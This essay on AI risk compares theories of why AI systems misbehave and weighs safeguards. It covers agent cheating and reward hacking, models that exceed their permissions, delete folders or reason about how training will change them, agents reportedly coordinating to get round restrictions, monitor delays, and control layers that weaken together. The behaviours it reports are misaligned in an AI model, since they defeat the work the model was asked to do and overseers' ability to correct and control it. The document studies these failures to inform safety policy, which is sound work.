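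Someone who had read only Bostrom might have predicted this behaviour, which counts somewhat in favour of his account. It is also the only result here in which models look beyond the current task to the goals of later systems. However, Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour grew out of elaborate attempts to work out what training was rewarding, which would make it a by-product of gaming the grading. The request for a negative reward fits that guess badly if the model's only goal is reward. It fits better with a model that has learned to care about good conduct, or to sound as if it does.

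The authors give no rate beyond "occasionally", and a few transcripts can't show that the reasoning is a stable drive. The reasoning appeared in models from two developers, which suggests a shared cause. The developers may have used similar training methods, or both models may have been trained on what people write about AI systems protecting their goals. Training a small model with and without such writing would help distinguish these explanations.

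### Failures that stay close to the task

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* uses the term "bounded misalignment" for Barak's observation that current models' failures are usually related to the job and seldom serve a hidden goal. Barak relies on this claim to argue that AI systems can monitor one another without colluding.

In a footnote, Barak says that the essay neither defines the term precisely nor justifies the claim that it describes most current failures. Barak does give a reason to think the absence of scheming is informative. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture with a chain of reasoning whose summary alone ran to 125 pages, so an inability to plan can't explain the lack of long secret plans. Others may answer that models scheme too well for anyone to catch them. Barak accepts that testing for scheming is difficult and will become harder,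 and wants developers to look for it throughout training, before a model is skilled enough to hide it.

Complaints from users broadly fit Barak's description. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which an AI system sorted into overlapping categories. Of these reports, 43.4% involve overeagerness, 17.2% destructive actions, 6.0% cheating of the kind that Gray Swan measures, and 0.4% hidden backdoors. Nobody has verified the reports, and people complain about what they notice. They can easily spot a deleted folder, but a well-made fake solution may go unreported, as would a secret long-term goal.

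Betley and colleagues' model is a clear exception to bounded misalignment, since hostility to humanity is unrelated to a question about being bored, but producing the model took deliberately bad training. The Anthropic experiment is a more worrying exception because cheating in realistic training environments had the same kind of effect.

### Which results tell the views apart

| Result | Convergent power-seeking | Gaming the grading | Separate causes |
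|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs produce more scattered errors | Little bearing | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| Insecure code leads to hostility elsewhere | Not predicted | Not predicted by itself | Counts against |
| Cheating varies from 0.8% to 62.8% | Counts against a drive that rises with capability alone | Fits if graders differ in quality | Fits |
| Agents copy cheats labelled as rejected | Not predicted | Counts against the simplest version | Fits |
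| Models reason about how training will change them | Fits | Fits as a by-product | Not predicted |
| Agents exceed their permissions to complete a test | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Most known failures stay close to the task | Counts slightly against | Fits | Fits |

The experiments on narrow training distinguish best between the threat models, because the researchers changed one behaviour and several others changed with it. This makes it hard to believe that each kind of misbehaviour has a separate source. The experiments don't support instrumental convergence, though, because the shared cause they found was something like a character, and whether it appeared depended on what the training seemed to imply about the assistant. The variation in cheating rates is less useful for distinguishing between the models, because it counts against a fixed drive but not against a shared mechanism that developers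 control with varying success.

Gaming the grading currently explains more of these results than instrumental convergence does, though imitation and character are also needed to explain them. This is partly because testers have mostly looked for cheating and have given agents tasks with a score at the end. For a fairer comparison, researchers could give agents many unrelated jobs and independently vary whether a fake solution would pass the check and whether agents could get extra access that would not improve their score. If agents are gaming the grading, they should cheat when the check is weak and ignore the extra access. If instrumental convergence is at work, agents with goals reaching beyond the job should take the access anyway, across many kinds of job, and more capable agents should take it more often as long as they don't think anyone is watching.

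## Choosing safeguards when the threat model may be wrong

Tests of current AI systems don't show which mechanism, if any, accounts for most of the danger, and developers and governments have to choose safeguards before anyone knows. If a single-mechanism argument is right and power-seeking is nearly the whole problem, they should concentrate their money on detecting it and training it out, or avoid building systems that could act on it. If a pluralist argument is right, they should spread the money across DNA screening, software security, monitoring of AI agents, limits on what governments may do with AI, and other safeguards.

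### When concentrating pays

Suppose the total risk of existential catastrophe is 10%, counting each possible catastrophe once, under the route that causes it. A government can afford one of two programmes. The focused programme cuts the risk from one mechanism by 90% and leaves the rest untouched, while the broad programme cuts every risk by 40%. If the mechanism's share of the total risk is m, the focused programme is better when

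0.9 × m > 0.4, or m > 0.44.

| Mechanism's share of the risk | Risk left by the focused programme | Risk left by the broad programme |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| 44% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 0% | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Spreading the effort can be the worse mistake here, even though it looks like the cautious choice. A government loses 5 percentage points of safety if it spreads its effort when a single mechanism is the whole danger, compared with 4 if it concentrates on a mechanism that doesn't exist.

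Concentrating on one mechanism may not be justified even if it is the largest source of danger. If that mechanism accounts for 40% of the total risk, the focused programme removes 36% of the total and the broad one removes 40%.

Someone unsure about the mechanism has to average over the possibilities, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones. Suppose a minister thinks a theory of power-seeking has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, the total risk is 20%, of which power-seeking contributes 18 points. If it is wrong, the total is 4% and power-seeking contributes nothing. The minister's average risk is then 12%, and power-seeking accounts for 9 of those 12 points, or 75%. The focused programme would leave a risk of 3.9%, and the broad one 7.2%. So someone only half convinced of a theory that implies high risk may still have good reason to act mainly on it.

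The assumption that the focused programme would cut the mechanism's risk by 90% is the hardest part of the example to defend. If it would cut that risk by only half, focusing on the mechanism is the better choice only when the mechanism accounts for more than 80% of the total risk. People can be right about the source of the danger without knowing how to reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares think one mechanism dominates, but they don't trust any known alignment method to deal with it, so they want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

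The rule also fails when the risks are very large. Suppose two independent mechanisms each have an 80% chance of destroying humanity. Each accounts for half the danger, so the rule favours the focused programme. But that programme leaves an 82% chance of destruction (1 − 0.92 × 0.2), while the broad one leaves 73% (1 − 0.52²), because a humanity that escapes the first mechanism will probably be destroyed by the second. With two risks of 1% each, the focused programme is better, leaving a 1.1% chance of destruction compared with 1.2% for the broad one. Pessimists who believe in several deadly mechanisms therefore have more reason than optimists to spread their effort.

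### Safeguards that work against each other

The focused programme in the example does no harm elsewhere, but real safeguards often do. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes a conflict between control and distribution. Restricting the strongest models to the government and a few trusted companies keeps them away from terrorists, but it also gives those few an advantage over everyone else. Today, a government that wants to go after its opponents needs officials who will do it, and some of them would leak the plan or resign, whereas AI systems might do neither. Barak would therefore give courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI too.

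A list of threats isn't a plan, even if it gives each one a probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk from misuse is 3% and the risk that a small group seizes power is 2%. If restricting access halves the first and doubles the second, the total rises from 5% to 5.5%. If it halves the first and raises the second by half, the total falls to 4.5%. To know which case applies, somebody has to estimate how each safeguard affects every threat on the list, including those it wasn't meant to address. Side effects also change the break-even point. If the focused programme raised all the other risks by a fifth, the mechanism would have to account for about 55% of the total risk, not 44%.

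The right safeguard can differ from one threat to the next. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, which favours wide access, because AI makes programming cheap enough to fix old bugs and gives a small hospital the equivalent of a round-the-clock security team. Barak is less sure about biological weapons and wants models to refuse dangerous requests, but only as a delay, because freely available models keep improving and the knowledge will spread. Barak wants societies to use that time to screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks early and prepare vaccines.

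A pause in AI development could let alignment research catch up, but it could also protect the leading companies from competitors, and the intrusive inspections needed to verify a pause could concentrate power in the inspectors. The size of these effects depends on how the pause is designed. Barak was pleasantly surprised that a plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project included open research and wide access to AI.

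Barak names measures that would help in most scenarios, including better technical methods for trusting and controlling AI, stronger defences against attacks, and laws that stop anyone from using AI to spy on people or grab power. Barak's case for continuing to release powerful models to the public is more contestable, and it suits OpenAI, where Barak works. Barak argues that a North Korean intelligence officer would be willing to risk a refusal but not detection. But detection requires reading what users write, and Barak also calls privacy one of the strongest protections against totalitarianism. The proposed compromise is to have AI systems do the monitoring under strict rules about what they may report, with no human access to the data. Even if that works, it can't deter anyone who runs a freely available model on their own computers.

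### Several layers with the same weakness

Defence in depth means using several safeguards, each meant to be enough alone, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. It appeals to people who distrust their own threat model, since one safeguard may stop a threat that another wasn't designed for. Dung and Mai contrast it with the older hope of finding one extremely dependable solution to alignment. But the protection depends on the safeguards failing for different reasons, which the Swiss cheese model of accidents also assumes.

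Dung and Mai find that the techniques easiest for developers to adopt are the least independent of one another. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings by an AI system, and a third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. All three build on the same standard training process and share nearly all the weaknesses that Dung and Mai consider. Each could fail if a model learned early on to feign good behaviour, or if judging a piece of work turned out to be almost as hard as doing it. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, avoids most of these weaknesses. But it would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future, so a company that chose it would fall behind its rivals.

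A safeguard that fails more often can add more protection if its failures overlap less with those of the safeguard already in place. Suppose the existing safeguard fails in 10 of 100 dangerous cases. If a second safeguard fails in only 5 cases, all of them among those 10, then 5 still get through. If the second instead fails in 30 cases, independently of the first, then 3 get through on average.

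Dung and Mai suggest debate and representation engineering as one promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the two collude. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns behind a behaviour. This doesn't depend on a second system's honesty, but it might miss a model that had learned to deceive before the researchers began. Each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses. Neither protects against a model that behaves well in situations like its training and badly in new ones, and only Scientist AI, among the seven techniques, avoids this problem. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve, so that another training method would be ready if models began to resist shutdown.

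These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not experimental results, and they leave out monitoring, testing and regulation, which may fail for quite different reasons. All seven techniques also guard only against misalignment, so adding more of the same kind would not protect against other threats. A developer could use every one of them successfully and still give a general a perfectly obedient system for a coup.

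### Hazard analysis that starts from the loss

Engineers can look for missing safeguards without starting from a mechanism by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's STAMP. An analyst first lists the unacceptable losses, then works back to the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who controls what and what feedback they receive, and checks whether it would be dangerous to give each instruction in the diagram, to withhold it, or to give it too late. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turned the method into a guideline for AI systems in general.

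Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied it to an AI coding agent used inside the company that developed the agent. The company was imaginary, based on what real ones have published. One loss they considered was people losing control of the company's own code and computers. One condition that could lead to this loss was a mismatch between the safeguards and what the model could do. The safety team's command to stop the agent, though correct, counted as a dangerous instruction if it arrived after the damage.

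The response to an alert can come too late even when every part of the system works. The alert may wait in a queue, or the company may require approvals that take longer than the agent needs to act. The public material describes monitoring with a 30-minute delay, during which a fast agent could make many changes. Real delays can be far longer. According to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet and were coordinating to get round its restrictions.

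A stop command that arrives late is dangerous whether the agent is seeking power, gaming a grader or overeagerly deleting the wrong folder. Shortening the delay is therefore a good safeguard for someone who doesn't know which of these to expect. It doesn't help against a terrorist with a stolen model, so it is robust only across threat models in which a developer is running the system.

Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM, Hollnagel's method, to examine how layers that start out independent can come to fail together. In their imaginary company, the same group of managers sets the agent's permissions, the reviewers' rules and the monitor's alarm threshold. Over several months they grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressure to work faster drives them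 all, so every layer weakens at once. In another pattern, the human reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code, which makes the last safeguard partly dependent on the system it is supposed to check.

Like most accident models, FRAM doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. Because the researchers had only public documents, they can't say whether any company's safeguards have drifted in this way. They also decline to rank the hazards because the data needed isn't public, so a developer is left with a long list and no indication of what to fix first.

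A thorough analysis does not show that every hazard has been found. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that STPA can reveal hazards that less structured methods miss, but that no known method is guaranteed to find them all. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that the more detailed such an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for safety.

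### What official lists cover

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is close to pluralist in form. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories whose models carry systemic risk commit to identify the risks through a structured process, write scenarios for each one, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with a model. They must all assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The European Commission's reason, quoted by ASIS International, is that some models could make such weapons easier to develop or could escape control.

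The four risks do not include a small group seizing power with obedient AI, or an institution gradually losing the ability to make its own decisions. A developer might still have to consider both, because the process also covers wider types of risk, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. But the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that the safety chapter applies to models, not to the systems people build with them. A model's developer is badly placed to notice that a ministry is losing its ability to make decisions by relying on the model.

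The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers a wider range of risks, grouped into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as the effects on jobs and human autonomy. It can include gradual dependence on AI because it assesses evidence and doesn't have to turn each risk into a test that a company could pass or fail. For the same reason, it recommends no particular policies. It has no separate category for people who use AI to seize power.

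Developers' own safety frameworks are narrower. Barak notes that those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI consider catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework also tracks AI that improves itself, and it requires a qualifying risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria are sensible for a company that needs thresholds for its tests, but they favour the failure scenarios that are easiest to test. A slow handover of decisions might be impossible to remedy, but nobody has a good way to measure it before release, so the criteria exclude it for a reason unrelated to its probability.

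Carlucci and colleagues found a different gap in the published frameworks and related documents, which identify someone who can widen a model's use before an audit is complete but nobody who can narrow it again. Companies may well have given someone that power without saying so, but outsiders can't check. A framework that covers every threat on the list is of little use if no one has the authority to act on it.

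### A bill built around one threat

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is based on the fear that AI more capable than people would escape human control. It has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

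The bill is broader than its title suggests, because it would ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The ban would therefore cover some misuse as well as misalignment. Its sponsors cite agents that have already escaped their developers' control, new bioweapons, danger to democratic institutions and the financial system, and the power of a few technology companies. Because a system that nobody builds can't seek power, help a terrorist or serve a dictator, an argument about one threat can lead to a safeguard against several.

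This breadth could make the bill outlaw AI systems already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one listed trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors themselves say today's models have. Banning those models would also end whatever good they do, including any help they give to the defenders in Barak's cybersecurity example. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection is weak when the possible harm is an existential catastrophe, because it would then be too late to legislate, but much stronger for a trait such as deceiving humans, which many harmless systems have to some degree.

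The ban itself wouldn't cover other routes to catastrophe, though the new department might write rules for them. A government agency can become dependent on AI that is no more capable than its staff, and criminals can do serious damage with systems that have none of the listed traits. A department that approves every advanced system would also have a great deal of power over who gets to use AI, so the bill could weaken a few companies' control of the technology while strengthening the government's.

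Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks it might win some Republican votes. Such a bill would focus much more narrowly on one route to catastrophe. If most of the danger comes from AI systems that improve faster than people can follow, a narrow law that passes could do more good than a broad one that doesn't. But it wouldn't stop terrorists from using existing models, so its value depends on how much of the risk comes from those models.
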